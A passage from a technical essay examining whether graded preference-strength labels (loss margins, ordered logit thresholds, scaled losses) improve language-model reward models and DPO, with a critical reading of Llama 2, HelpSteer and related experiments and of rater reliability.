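| 5 | 5 | 2.5 to 7.5 | 85% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 to 15 | 99% | 0.01 |

The noise in the model has a fixed size, so increasing the rewards and thresholds has the same effect as assuming that raters make fewer errors. If the model fits every label perfectly, there is no evidence of rater errors, and the rewards and thresholds grow without limit. The estimated strength of a team that has never lost is infinite for the same reason.

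Contradictory labels would eventually stop the growth, because the loss for a pair outside its band rises in proportion to the multiplier. In Afsharrad and colleagues' experiment the thresholds nevertheless kept growing throughout training, the outer ones fastest. Their remedy is to add a penalty to the loss:

λ × (sum of the squared thresholds).

Doubling the thresholds quadruples the penalty, so they eventually stop growing. With λ = 1, the thresholds soon settled. With λ = 0.1, they moved in jumps, and the researchers discarded versions of the model saved during a jump because the rewards were unreliable. The best values of λ were between 0.1 and 5, depending on the model and dataset.

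Learned thresholds still improve on hand-set values, because the data now determine the spacing between labels. But where the labels don't determine the overall scale of the rewards, it depends on λ, which the developer chooses. The size of the rewards matters in reinforcement learning, so a developer who uses them there still relies on one arbitrary number, though no longer on several.

The thresholds can also be symmetric or asymmetric. With symmetric thresholds, "B is much better" begins as far above zero as "A is much better" begins below it, and the seven labels need three thresholds instead of six. Using symmetric thresholds amounts to assuming that swapping the two answers on the screen would reverse the label. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if people behave this way, the thresholds must be symmetric.

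They also suggest that people might be more cautious about strong praise than about strong criticism, which would call for asymmetric thresholds. But "B is much better than A" both praises B and criticises A, so the two sides can differ only if position affects raters or the order of the answers carries some other information. In HelpSteer2, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether people favour what they read last or whether stronger models had written more of the second answers. Asymmetric thresholds would adjust for either effect, which is right for position bias but wrong if the second answers really were better. In Afsharrad and colleagues' tests, symmetric thresholds usually did better.

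### From ties to ordered labels

Statisticians met a simple form of this problem long before language models, because tasters sometimes cannot say which of two products they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model has no place for a tie. In 1967 P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added one by changing the chance that A beats B to

P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + θ × w(B)),

where θ is at least 1. The same formula with A and B exchanged gives the chance that B wins, and whatever remains is the chance of a tie. If log θ = 1, two equally good products tie 46% of the time.

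In terms of latent strength, the formula is σ(s(A) − s(B) − log θ). The Llama 2 loss contains the same expression, with log θ as the loss margin. Rao and Kupper also gave ties a probability, so θ can be estimated from the number of ties in the data. The Llama 2 loss uses only the formula for a win, so its loss margin can't be estimated this way.

Peter McCullagh described the general regression model for ordered categories in 1980, and in 1992 Alan Agresti adapted such models to paired comparisons in which people report a strength of preference. One of his two versions has thresholds on a scale of perceived differences, as in the ordered logit model. The other makes the odds between neighbouring categories depend on the difference in strength between the two items, which is how Szczecinski's football ratings handle narrow and big wins. The statistics of graded comparisons were therefore more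 than thirty years old when Afsharrad and colleagues wrote that nobody had applied such models to preference learning, though their claim may be true of reward models for language models.

*Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) applies the same model to a technique from decision analysis in which people show how strongly they prefer one level of a criterion to another by placing cards between them. Learned thresholds convert perceived strength into a number of cards, and a minimum distance between thresholds keeps them from merging. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so a fourth card can stand for a larger step than the first. If no cards are allowed, the model reduces to the ordinary logistic model for a choice.

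### Strength labels in DPO

In DPO, a developer can subtract a number from the implicit reward gap in the same way. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) calls the number an offset. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the formula as

offset = α × f( score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer ),

where f is an increasing function and α sets how strongly the offset counts. The scores can come from people, as they did in the original paper's experiment on summaries. With an offset of zero, the method is ordinary DPO.

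The choice of α matters because an implicit reward is β times a change in log-probability. With β = 0.1, a gap exceeds an offset of 1 only if the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown about 22,000-fold since the start of training. For an offset of 3, the factor is about ten trillion. Small changes per token can produce these large factors, because an answer's probability is a product over all its tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens, making each of them about 5% more likely is enough for an offset of 1. A longer answer needs a smaller change per token to reach the same offset, so Khorasani and colleagues tested a version that divides each answer's change in log-probability by its number of tokens.

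Afsharrad and colleagues show that the ordered logit loss also applies to DPO, with the implicit reward gap replacing the explicit one. The thresholds need the same penalty because they would otherwise grow for the same reason. Afsharrad and colleagues left experiments on the DPO version for later work.

All of these losses assume that raters are equally noisy on every question. The noise level q that Khorasani and colleagues give each question, which they limit to between 0.5 and 2, can enter a DPO loss with a loss margin in two places:

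loss = −log σ( gap/q − m ) or loss = −log σ( (gap − m)/q ).

Suppose q = 2 for a poem request, q = 0.5 for a question about medicine doses, and m = 3 for "much better". Under the formula on the left, the gap has to exceed 6 for the poem and 1.5 for the medicine question to clear the margin. This is appropriate if raters require a bigger difference when opinions vary. Under the formula on the right, the gap has to exceed 3 in both cases, which is appropriate if "much better" means the same everywhere. The noise then only affects how steeply the loss changes around that point.

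An ordered logit model can also include the noise level, by dividing the distance from the gap to each threshold by q. This helps with the poems that divided raters four to one. With q = 1, the fitted gap implies that 97% of people prefer B. With q = 2, it implies 92%, which is closer to the actual 80%. The improvement depends on all questions having the same thresholds. If each question had its own thresholds, wider bands would fit the labels just as well as a higher noise level.

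## Do strength labels make reward models better?

In a fair test, a researcher trains two reward models from the same language model on the same pairs, but uses the strength labels for only one of them. The researcher then counts how often each model gives the better answer the higher reward on unseen pairs. This accuracy depends only on the order of the two rewards, so a model can do well even if its reward gaps are the wrong size. In the two experiments closest to this design, strength labels raised overall accuracy by 0 to 1.2 percentage points.

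### Meta adds a loss margin, then removes it

Meta ran the larger of the two tests while developing Llama 2. It had more than 1.4 million comparisons from its own raters and about 1.5 million from public datasets. It trained three versions of the helpfulness reward model, one with the plain loss, one with loss margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and one with margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

Overall accuracy was 62.5% with the plain loss, 63.0% with the small loss margins and 62.9% with the large ones. Most of the gain came from pairs that raters had labeled "significantly better", where the large loss margins raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7%. On pairs with the weakest label, accuracy fell from 54.5% to 54.3%. Raters agree less often about such pairs, so a reward model has less to learn from them.

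The loss margins also pushed the rewards towards high and low extremes, and the large set had a stronger effect. Accuracy does not measure this change, but reinforcement learning can be sensitive to it.

For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta removed the loss margin because its benefit had shrunk as the data grew, but published no figures for this. Meta still used strength labels to filter the data, discarding pairs with either of the two weaker labels. A loss margin could then only separate "significantly better" from "better", which might have reduced its benefit even without more data. Meta's decision is therefore evidence about one loss function more than about whether the labels are worth collecting.

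### The same pairs with three losses

Wang and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, using 6,766 pairs from Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each contain a question, a better answer and a worse one. The overall score is the average accuracy across four categories (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning).

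| Starting model | Plain loss | Loss margin | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Llama 3.1, already trained to predict helpfulness scores | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The loss margin made no difference in the first row and added 0.3 points in the second. The scaled loss added about one point in both.

The second row is a weaker test of the labels than it appears, because the starting model had learned to predict the raters' separate helpfulness scores before it saw any comparisons. The difference between two of these scores has a correlation of 0.90 with the strength label, so even the "plain" model in this row had learned from cardinal information. The starting model scored 93.0 without further training. Training it further with the plain loss lowered its score slightly, and only the scaled loss raised it.

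Part of a one-point gain could be luck. The choice of test tasks alone gives each overall score a standard error of roughly half a point, although the error in the difference between two models' scores is smaller if they fail on the same tasks. Training adds more variation. When Wang and colleagues removed 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench, under half a percent of the total, and retrained their 93.7 model, it scored 93.3. The 0.3-point gain from a loss margin is no larger than that 0.4-point drop. The scaled loss's gain is two or three times as large as the margin's and appears in both rows, so it is more believable, though the rows share their data and test.

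The researchers also used RewardBench to choose which version of each model to report. They saved a checkpoint every ten training steps, tested up to four checkpoints for each of three learning rates, and reported the highest score. Every loss had the same advantage, but picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the reported scores and makes small differences between them harder to trust.

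The category scores are another reason for caution. With the first starting model, the scaled loss gained 3.2 points in Chat-Hard and 2.7 in Safety, and lost 1.9 in Reasoning. The loss margin left the average unchanged, but gained 4.1 points in Safety and lost 1.8 in Chat-Hard and 3.1 in Reasoning. HelpSteer2 contains no unsafe prompts, so better information about strength is unlikely to have caused the changes in Safety. In part of Chat-Hard, GPT-4 decided which answer was correct, so a higher score there may partly reflect agreement with GPT-4.

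RewardBench was also nearly saturated by then. The best competing model scored 93.8, and only a few tenths of a point separated the leaders. Wang and colleagues reached 94.1 by taking the change in weights from the starting model to the scaled-loss model and extending it further in the same direction. They did not try this with the other two losses, so the 94.1 adds no evidence for strength labels.

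Cleaning the data mattered about as much as the choice of loss. The model that scored 93.7 was trained without the tasks on which raters disagreed most. Putting these back lowered its score to 92.7, and using every rater's label instead of the three most similar ones lowered it to 92.3. Strength labels also help with this kind of cleaning, because they show whether raters disagreed mildly or sharply about a pair.

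Liu and colleagues, whose theorem favours finer scales, also reported better reward models with finer labels. But a larger reward model supplied the labels in their experiments, so they tested labels that follow the theory's assumptions, without establishing whether people's labels do.

### Six losses that all use the labels

The ordered logit model was meant to use strength labels better than earlier losses. Afsharrad and colleagues compared it with a loss margin, a scaled loss and soft labels, using three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They also tried an "all-threshold" loss, which penalises a reward gap for every threshold it falls on the wrong side of. The table gives each method's average score on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder test, over the six combinations of model and dataset.

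| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Scaled loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Loss margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| All-threshold loss | 75.3% | 60.7% |
| Ordered logit, asymmetric thresholds | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |

The symmetric ordered logit model has the best average on both tests, but on RewardBench it came first in three of the six combinations of model and dataset. The scaled loss came first in both combinations with the Mistral model. Soft labels came first with the Zephyr model on HelpSteer2 but last with the other two models on the same data.

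All six methods use strength labels, so this comparison can show which loss uses them best but not whether they help. The table would need to include the plain loss, which ignores strength, to show whether all six methods beat it or some do worse.

In a more direct test, Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved labels one step up or down, so that "slightly better" became either "better" or a tie. Accuracy barely fell even when they moved every label. However many labels they moved, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels.

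They credit the learned thresholds with absorbing the errors. Thresholds can correct for raters who are all too generous or all too strict, but these labels moved in both directions. A simpler explanation is that most of the accuracy came from which response raters preferred, because a one-step move can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses it. The spread of almost four points is also about as large as the differences between methods in the table, where each method had only one training run per combination.

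### 282 errors against 433

In a separate analysis, Afsharrad and colleagues did include the plain loss. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2 and counted the pairs, out of 2,985 in RewardBench, for which it gave the worse answer the higher reward. The plain model made 433 errors (85.5% accuracy) and the symmetric ordered logit model made 282 (90.6%). That gain in accuracy is about four times the gain from the scaled loss in Nvidia's experiment.

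The count of 282 is hard to reconcile with the main results, where the same method, model and dataset scored 94.1% in Chat, 72.8% in Chat-Hard, 89.7% in Safety and 80.4% in Reasoning. Given the number of tasks in each category, those scores imply roughly 400 to 500 errors. The two results must come from different checkpoints or scoring methods, and the size of the improvement is uncertain until someone explains the discrepancy.

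The two losses may also have used different amounts of data. The ordered logit model can learn from the 1,911 ties among HelpSteer2's 8,677 training pairs, but the plain loss can use only pairs with a winner. If the ties were left out for the plain loss, the ordered logit model had 28% more pairs. A tie is useful information about strength, but a developer could collect it by adding a single "about the same" option to the form.

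Afsharrad and colleagues put more emphasis on the size of the errors. When the plain model ranked a pair wrongly, it gave the worse answer a reward that was 3.827 higher on average. The ordered logit model's average was 0.501, which is 87% lower. They conclude that the ordered logit model's mistakes are mostly close calls, and that it would be safer to use in reinforcement learning.

But the units of reward differ between the two models. If we divide all the plain model's rewards by 7.6, it will rank every pair as before and still make 433 errors, but their average size will fall to 0.50. Its largest error will fall from about 20 to about 2.6, close to the ordered logit model's largest of about 2.5. A change of units alone would therefore produce the whole reported fall in error size, including the disappearance of the extreme errors.

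There is also good reason to expect such a change. The penalty on the ordered logit model's thresholds also keeps its rewards small, and in a run on HelpSteer3 without the penalty, the rewards grew throughout training. The plain loss has no such penalty, so training can keep widening the reward gap on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

Long training makes this worse. The models in the main comparison trained for eight passes through the data. Nvidia's researchers stopped after one because further training with the Bradley–Terry losses caused overfitting and a much higher loss on new pairs. Afsharrad and colleagues chose among checkpoints mainly by accuracy, which does not penalise a model for enormous gaps.

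A developer who wants smaller rewards can divide them by a constant or raise β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original language model. Dividing the rewards by 7.6 has the same effect on the solution of the reinforcement learning problem as multiplying β by 7.6. Researchers comparing error sizes should first divide each model's errors by its typical reward gap. Alternatively, they could check whether pairs with a predicted win rate of 90% go the predicted way 90% of the time.

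Predicting the labels themselves is a better test of whether a model has learned the sizes of preferences, because the thresholds adjust to the model's units. On the 448 new pairs, the ordered logit model predicted 29.7% of the labels exactly and 72.5% to within one step. Always guessing "tie" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one step about 55% of the time, because about 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs are ties and another 33% have a slight preference one way or the other.

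The ordered logit model clearly beats this guess, so it has learned something about strength. The models trained with a loss margin, a scaled loss or soft labels do worse than the guess, coming within one step of the label no more than 48.7% of the time. Their poor results may partly come from their thresholds, which Afsharrad and colleagues fitted to the training pairs, where an overfitted model has unusually large gaps. Fitting the thresholds to a separate set of pairs would have been fairer. The ordered logit model overfitted too, since it predicted 60.2% of the labels exactly on its training pairs, twice its rate on new ones.

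### Strength labels in direct training

Researchers can use DPO to test the labels without a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model with plain, loss-margin and scaled versions of DPO. They used AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers to 805 instructions against those of a reference model. The resulting models won 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0% of these comparisons, with a standard error of about 1.7 points each. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, they scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with margins of error of nearly 3 points.

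The researchers ranked scaled DPO best and took this as a sign that preference strength matters, but the differences are far too small to support that. All three versions also scored below their starting model's 55.7 on Arena Hard.

For reinforcement learning, the same study mainly used its best reward model, the extrapolated one trained with the scaled loss. With the PPO algorithm, the language model scored 58.6 on Arena Hard when trained with this reward model and 49.3 when trained with an older one that had learned only from raters' separate scores for each answer. This gap does not isolate the effect of strength labels, because the older reward model also started from a different language model and used a different kind of loss. The study's highest Arena Hard score, 85.0, came from another algorithm, REINFORCE, and has no comparison run with the older reward model.

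Khorasani and colleagues (2026) ran a broader set of DPO experiments on HelpSteer3, which has 36,299 comparisons without ties. They trained Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, then had each model answer two separate sets of 400 and 800 prompts. The Skywork reward model judged each answer against the answer from plain DPO. The table shows how often each method won, counting a tie as half a win.

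| Method | Strength labels? | 1B, 400 prompts | 1B, 800 prompts | 8B, 400 prompts | 8B, 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss margins of 1, 2 and 3 | Yes | 50.5% | 50.6% | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Loss margins of 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25 | Yes | 53.9% | 51.4% | 55.5% | 52.8% |
| Soft labels | Yes | 44.5% | 49.1% | 48.9% | 45.8% |
| SimPO | No | 54.1% | 51.2% | 61.0% | 58.9% |
| Loss margins, adjusted for length | Yes | – | – | 62.0% | 56.6% |
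| Loss margins, adjusted for length and noise | Yes | 62.6% | 61.5% | 68.0% | 65.3% |

The ordinary loss margin gives the smaller model no measurable benefit. With the larger model, it beats plain DPO 55.9% of the time over the two sets of prompts combined, plus or minus about 3 points. On the 800 prompts, it beats plain DPO 54.8% of the time, and plain DPO beats the untrained 8-billion-parameter model 59.4% of the time. Converted to differences in latent strength, the gain from adding the loss margin is about half the gain from plain DPO, so it would be useful if it were reliable.

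The table's second row differs from the first mainly in its loss margins, which are three-quarters as large. The larger model's combined win rate is 53.7%, a slightly smaller effect in the same direction. A different judge, GPT-4.1, was less favourable. On AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, the ordinary loss margin scored 15.7%, plain DPO 16.4% and the smaller loss margins 17.3%.

SimPO is a variant of DPO that averages log-probabilities over an answer's tokens and drops the comparison with the original model. It uses no strength labels, yet it beats the ordinary loss margin in all four columns. Compared with loss margins that include a length adjustment, it scores one point lower on the first set of prompts and two points higher on the second. These results give no sign that strength labels help further once a method accounts for length.

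The large gains appear only in the last row, where Khorasani and colleagues also adjust for each question's estimated noise level. In a direct match on the 800 prompts, this version beat the one with only a length adjustment 57.7% of the time. On AlpacaEval it scored 21.6%, compared with 17.8%. But both versions use the same strength labels, so the difference measures the effect of the noise adjustment. The missing experiment would remove the labels but keep the length and noise adjustments. It would also need a new way to estimate the noise, because the network that estimates it was trained with strength labels.

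The results also depend on tuning. In a smaller test on HelpSteer2, Khorasani and colleagues changed only the learning rate and the length of training for one of their methods, and its win rate ranged from 50.0% to 60.3%. Halving the method's loss margins or increasing them by half lowered its win rate from 60.3% to about 54%. They had chosen the margins on a separate set of 500 prompts but did not tune the competing methods as thoroughly. An advantage of a few points over plain DPO might therefore disappear if plain DPO were tuned as carefully.

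Random variation in training may be a smaller problem. The main results come from one run of each method, but the researchers repeated three earlier versions for the smaller model with a different random seed. These versions' win rates against a newly trained plain DPO model changed by at most 0.7 points.

A loss margin could also help for a reason unrelated to raters' opinions of strength. It keeps training the language model on pairs that plain DPO has almost stopped learning from, so the model may move further from its starting point in a fixed number of updates. A control could give every pair the same loss margin, which would produce this effect without strength labels. If that worked as well as margins of 1, 2 and 3, the labels would be unnecessary. SimPO uses a constant loss margin, but it changes too many other things to serve as this control.

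### Do labels act like extra data?

Meta's experience suggests an explanation for the mixed results. A strength label carries more information than a choice alone, so collecting strength labels might be like multiplying the number of comparisons by a fixed factor. Extra data helps most when data is scarce, so the benefit of the labels would shrink as the dataset grows.

In the earlier calculation for equal items, with normal noise and well-placed thresholds, a label on a six-point scale keeps 94% of the information in an exact difference and a choice keeps 64%, so 100 labels are worth about 147 choices. Suppose that a reward model trained on 10,000 choices is 8 percentage points below the best accuracy it could reach with unlimited data, and that this shortfall is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. If each label is worth 1.5 choices, training on 10,000 labels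 instead would reduce the shortfall to 8/√1.5, or about 6.5 points, and so raise accuracy by about 1.5 points.

| Comparisons | Shortfall with choices | Shortfall with labels | Gain from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.0 points | 6.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 100,000 | 2.5 points | 2.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8 points | 0.7 points | 0.1 points |

The starting shortfall and the square root are assumptions, but part of the evidence follows a similar pattern. The scaled loss gained about one point with 6,766 pairs, Meta's loss margins gained about half a point with far more data, and the gain shrank further for Llama 3. The explanation also fits the concentration of Meta's gain in the strongest pairs. A reward model has the most room to improve on those pairs, so ordinary extra data should help there too.

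Other results fit this explanation badly. Nvidia's loss margin brought no improvement on the small HelpSteer2 dataset, where the explanation predicts the largest benefit. This could be because a loss margin wastes much of the information in the labels, but that would make its gain for Llama 2 harder to explain. In the HelpSteer3 experiments, the loss margin helped the larger model more than the smaller one when both learned from the same comparisons. If larger models need less data to learn the same preferences, the smaller model should have gained more, although win rates against plain DPO measure this gain only indirectly.

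A benefit equivalent to a fixed multiple of the data doesn't always fade as the dataset grows. If accuracy rises by the same number of points each time the data doubles, having 1.5 times as much data always adds 0.58 times that number of points, however large the dataset is. The benefit fades only when the learning curve flattens. Meta's developers reported that accuracy was still improving with more data when they trained Llama 2, so a fixed multiple would explain a fading benefit in Llama 3 only if the curve had flattened by the time they removed the loss margin.

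None of these studies published the learning curves that could settle the question. HelpSteer3 is large enough for a first attempt. A researcher could train reward models on 2,000, 6,000, 18,000 and 36,000 of its comparisons, with and without the strength labels, and repeat each run with several random seeds. If labels act like extra data, models trained with them should need a constant fraction of the comparisons that models trained without them need to reach the same accuracy. The researcher could also train a third set of models on the same choices with the strength labels shuffled among the pairs. If these did as well as the models with the real labels, the gain would come from the loss function rather than from the raters' strength judgments.

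## How reliable are people's ratings of strength?

A strength label is useful only if it depends more on the two answers than on who rated them or when. If raters report strength inaccurately enough, asking for it can be worse than asking only which answer is better. Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets can be used to measure this error because three to five people labeled each pair independently.

### Agreement before and after filtering

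For HelpSteer2, raters chose one of six labels, which the dataset records as −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. Negative numbers favour the first answer, and 3 means the second is much better. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option because they wanted raters to commit to a preference and look harder for small differences.

The researchers reduced each pair to its three closest labels, then dropped any pair whose labels still spanned more than two points. For example, labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points. This rule removed 10% of the pairs.

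They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two raters of the same pair) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than they would if each rater's labels were shuffled randomly among the pairs. Because the formula squares the difference between ratings, a disagreement between −3 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and 1.

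The next table compares the published figures with those for three imaginary raters who roll a die for every label.

| Labels included | Kappa in HelpSteer2 | Kappa for random labels |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 0.489 | 0 |
| The three closest, if they span two points or less | 0.843 | 0.83 |
| The same, without averages that round to zero | 0.878 | 0.86 |

The random raters do almost as well as the real ones after filtering. Three dice can produce 216 combinations of labels, of which 60 span two points or less. Within those 60 the labels agree closely, because the rule has removed every combination in which they do not. (The random figures fall to 0.76 and 0.77 if kappa treats −1 and 1 as one step apart.)

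HelpSteer2's raters were certainly not choosing labels at random. The rule removed only 10% of their pairs, whereas it would have removed 72% if the labels had been random. The unfiltered kappa is also evidence of this, but the figure of 0.878 adds little. Even the 10% understates disagreement, because the rule can never remove a pair with five raters. At least three of the five must prefer the same answer, and three labels on the same side span at most two points, which the rule allows.

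Filtering can still be worthwhile, and Nvidia's reward model got worse when the researchers put the most disputed pairs back. But the relevant figure for how far to trust one new label from one new rater is 0.489. If raters use the six labels equally often, that corresponds to a typical difference of 2.2 points between two people, slightly more than the distance from "slightly better" to "much better". Averaging three raters without discarding any would raise the reliability to about 0.74, provided their errors are independent.

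Kappa also mixes agreement about which answer is better with agreement about how much better it is. Two raters who each pick the strength at random would score 0.86 if they always preferred the same answer, and about 0.49 if they preferred the same answer about four times in five. HelpSteer2's unfiltered kappa is therefore compatible with no agreement about strength beyond chance. That is unlikely, but ruling it out requires measuring agreement about strength separately, on pairs where both raters chose the same answer.

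### Do strong labels go with agreement?

If strength labels carry information, raters should agree more often about which answer is better when the labels are strong. The HelpSteer3 test by Khorasani and colleagues seemed to confirm this. When the other raters all preferred the same answer, the hidden rater agreed with them 96.35% of the time if the average strength they gave was at most 1.5, and every time if it was higher. The researchers caution that this does not show whether the steps between labels are equal.

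A more serious problem is that the way the dataset was filtered guaranteed the 100%. HelpSteer3 went through the same filter as HelpSteer2, so each pair has three labels that span no more than two points. Since −1 and 1 are already two points apart, a two-to-one split can survive the filter only if all three raters said "slightly better". If the two visible raters averaged more than 1.5, at least one of them had said "better" or "much better", and an opposing label would have removed the pair from the dataset. All of the roughly 118 dissenting labels therefore had to fall in the weak group.

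Unfiltered data look very different. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels for HelpSteer2, including pairs that Nvidia had dropped, and for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. They counted a pair as divergent if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them felt strongly. This happened in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs. Raters had strong preferences on both sides in 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of all MultiPref pairs.

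The HelpSteer2 strengths in that study came from the difference between each rater's separate scores for the two answers, with two points or more counting as strong. Direct comparisons might produce fewer clashes, but MultiPref's kappa was only 0.268 even though its raters compared the answers directly.

Zhang and colleagues also read samples of the divergent pairs to find out why people disagreed. A pair could have several causes.

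| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discussed the considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. A rater who wants a quick reply can sincerely call the short answer much better, while a rater who wants help deciding can say the same of the long one. Neither is mistaken, so asking them to be more careful would not make their labels agree.

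Classifying the causes of disagreement takes judgement. When three of the researchers independently assigned causes to new examples, their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6. Still, errors account for a minority of the cases in both datasets, so it is hard to treat all disagreement as noise around one correct label.

### Asking the same person again

Repeating a comparison can help to separate taste from carelessness, because a rater with firm tastes should give a similar label the second time.

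*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare pairs of answers to their past ChatGPT queries, where one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Someone with an 80% chance of picking a particular answer each time would agree with themselves at that rate.

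Raters repeated their preference for 74% of the pairs they had first labeled "much better" and 59% of those they had labeled "slightly better". This supports the idea that strong labels are more dependable, and here no filter guaranteed the result. But the gap of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be chance. Raters could also choose "about the same", so some of those who didn't repeat a preference may have switched to a tie, which is a smaller change than reversing it.

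Other studies have found steadier raters. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), raters gave exactly the same score 82% of the time on five repeated questions, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) had participants rate statements twice and kept only participants whose two sets of ratings agreed with a kappa above about 0.6. This removed 496 of the 1,524 people who supplied training data, about a third.

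People can be consistent in their own ratings and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again much later with the order reversed. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Yet agreement between different people on overall similarity was only 0.373, on a measure that runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The study measured similarity, not preference, but this pattern is what we would expect if each person has a stable standard that differs from other people's.

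Inconsistent raters can also shift the average rating. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent raters from two datasets. This moved mean ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale and changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If these raters had only added random error around everyone else's average, removing them should have left the means roughly unchanged.

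Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these ratings express no preference, because people asked for an answer will give one even when they have no opinion. Adding more raters would not help in that case, since there is no underlying preference for the average to estimate. The researchers expect the problem to be worst for questions about contested values, but accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

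*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment suggesting that people can be only weakly committed to a choice they have just made. Fifty participants picked the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choice on a new page. In 200 trials, the page showed the answer they had rejected and labeled it as their choice. Participants didn't notice the swap in 91% of these trials, and many defended the rejected answer by citing details found only in it.

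This makes a written justification weak evidence for a strength label, but it doesn't prove that the choices were arbitrary. A person can compare two texts carefully side by side, then forget which was which once only one is on the screen. Wu's participants gave no strength labels, so we don't know whether they would have noticed more often after calling an answer much better.

### Same preferences, different labels

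Even when no one exaggerates on purpose, raters who agree completely about the answers can give different labels if they set different thresholds for "much better".

Suppose two raters perceive differences in the same way, on a scale where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Rosa says "much better" whenever the difference she perceives exceeds 0.5, while Tom says it only when the difference exceeds 1.5. On evenly matched pairs, Rosa uses "much better" 62% of the time and Tom 13%. If Rosa perceives a difference of 0.6 on one pair and Tom perceives 1.4 on another, Rosa's pair gets the stronger label even though she perceived a smaller difference.

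Pooling their labels has different effects depending on who rates what:

- If both rate every pair, little goes wrong. The average label still rises with the perceived difference, and a split between "better" and "much better" shows that the difference lies between the two thresholds.
- If each pair goes to one of them at random, the mixture acts like extra noise. For evenly matched pairs, their labels keep 83% of the information in the exact difference if the analyst knows who gave each label, 78% if the analyst does not, and 64% if the analyst uses only the choices. Ignoring the thresholds wastes just over a quarter of what the labels added.
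- If Rosa rates all the poems and Tom all the medical questions, the error no longer averages out. With loss margins of 1 for "better" and 3 for "much better", the average loss margin is 2.2 for poems and 1.3 for medical questions, although the differences are the same. Collecting more labels would only make the model more certain that poems differ more in quality.

HelpSteer3 may contain a large-scale version of this last case. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 6,400 raters from two vendors labeled its 40,476 pairs. The raters at Scale AI mostly chose "better" in one direction or the other. The raters at Translated, who handled all the multilingual pairs, more often chose "slightly better", and their pairs most often averaged zero. The table adds HelpSteer2 for comparison.

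| Pairs | Vendor | Source of prompts | Most common judgements | Standard deviation of labels | Kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | WildChat | Strong | 2.04 | 0.896 |
| Science and engineering | Scale AI | WildChat | Strong | 2.06 | 0.894 |
| Code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Strong | 1.92 | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Hedged | 1.70 | 0.857 |
| HelpSteer2 | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Hedged | 1.72 | 0.878 |

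Nvidia's researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the answers differed less. These prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations people had with ChatGPT before April 2023, when users may have kept their requests simple because models were weaker.

Neither explanation fits every row. Scale AI's raters also produced the hedged labels in HelpSteer2, so the vendor can't be the only cause unless its training changed between the two projects. The code prompts also came from ShareGPT and still got strong labels, though this may be because it is easier to see that one program works and another doesn't. Giving both vendors the same few hundred pairs would show how much of the difference comes from the raters.

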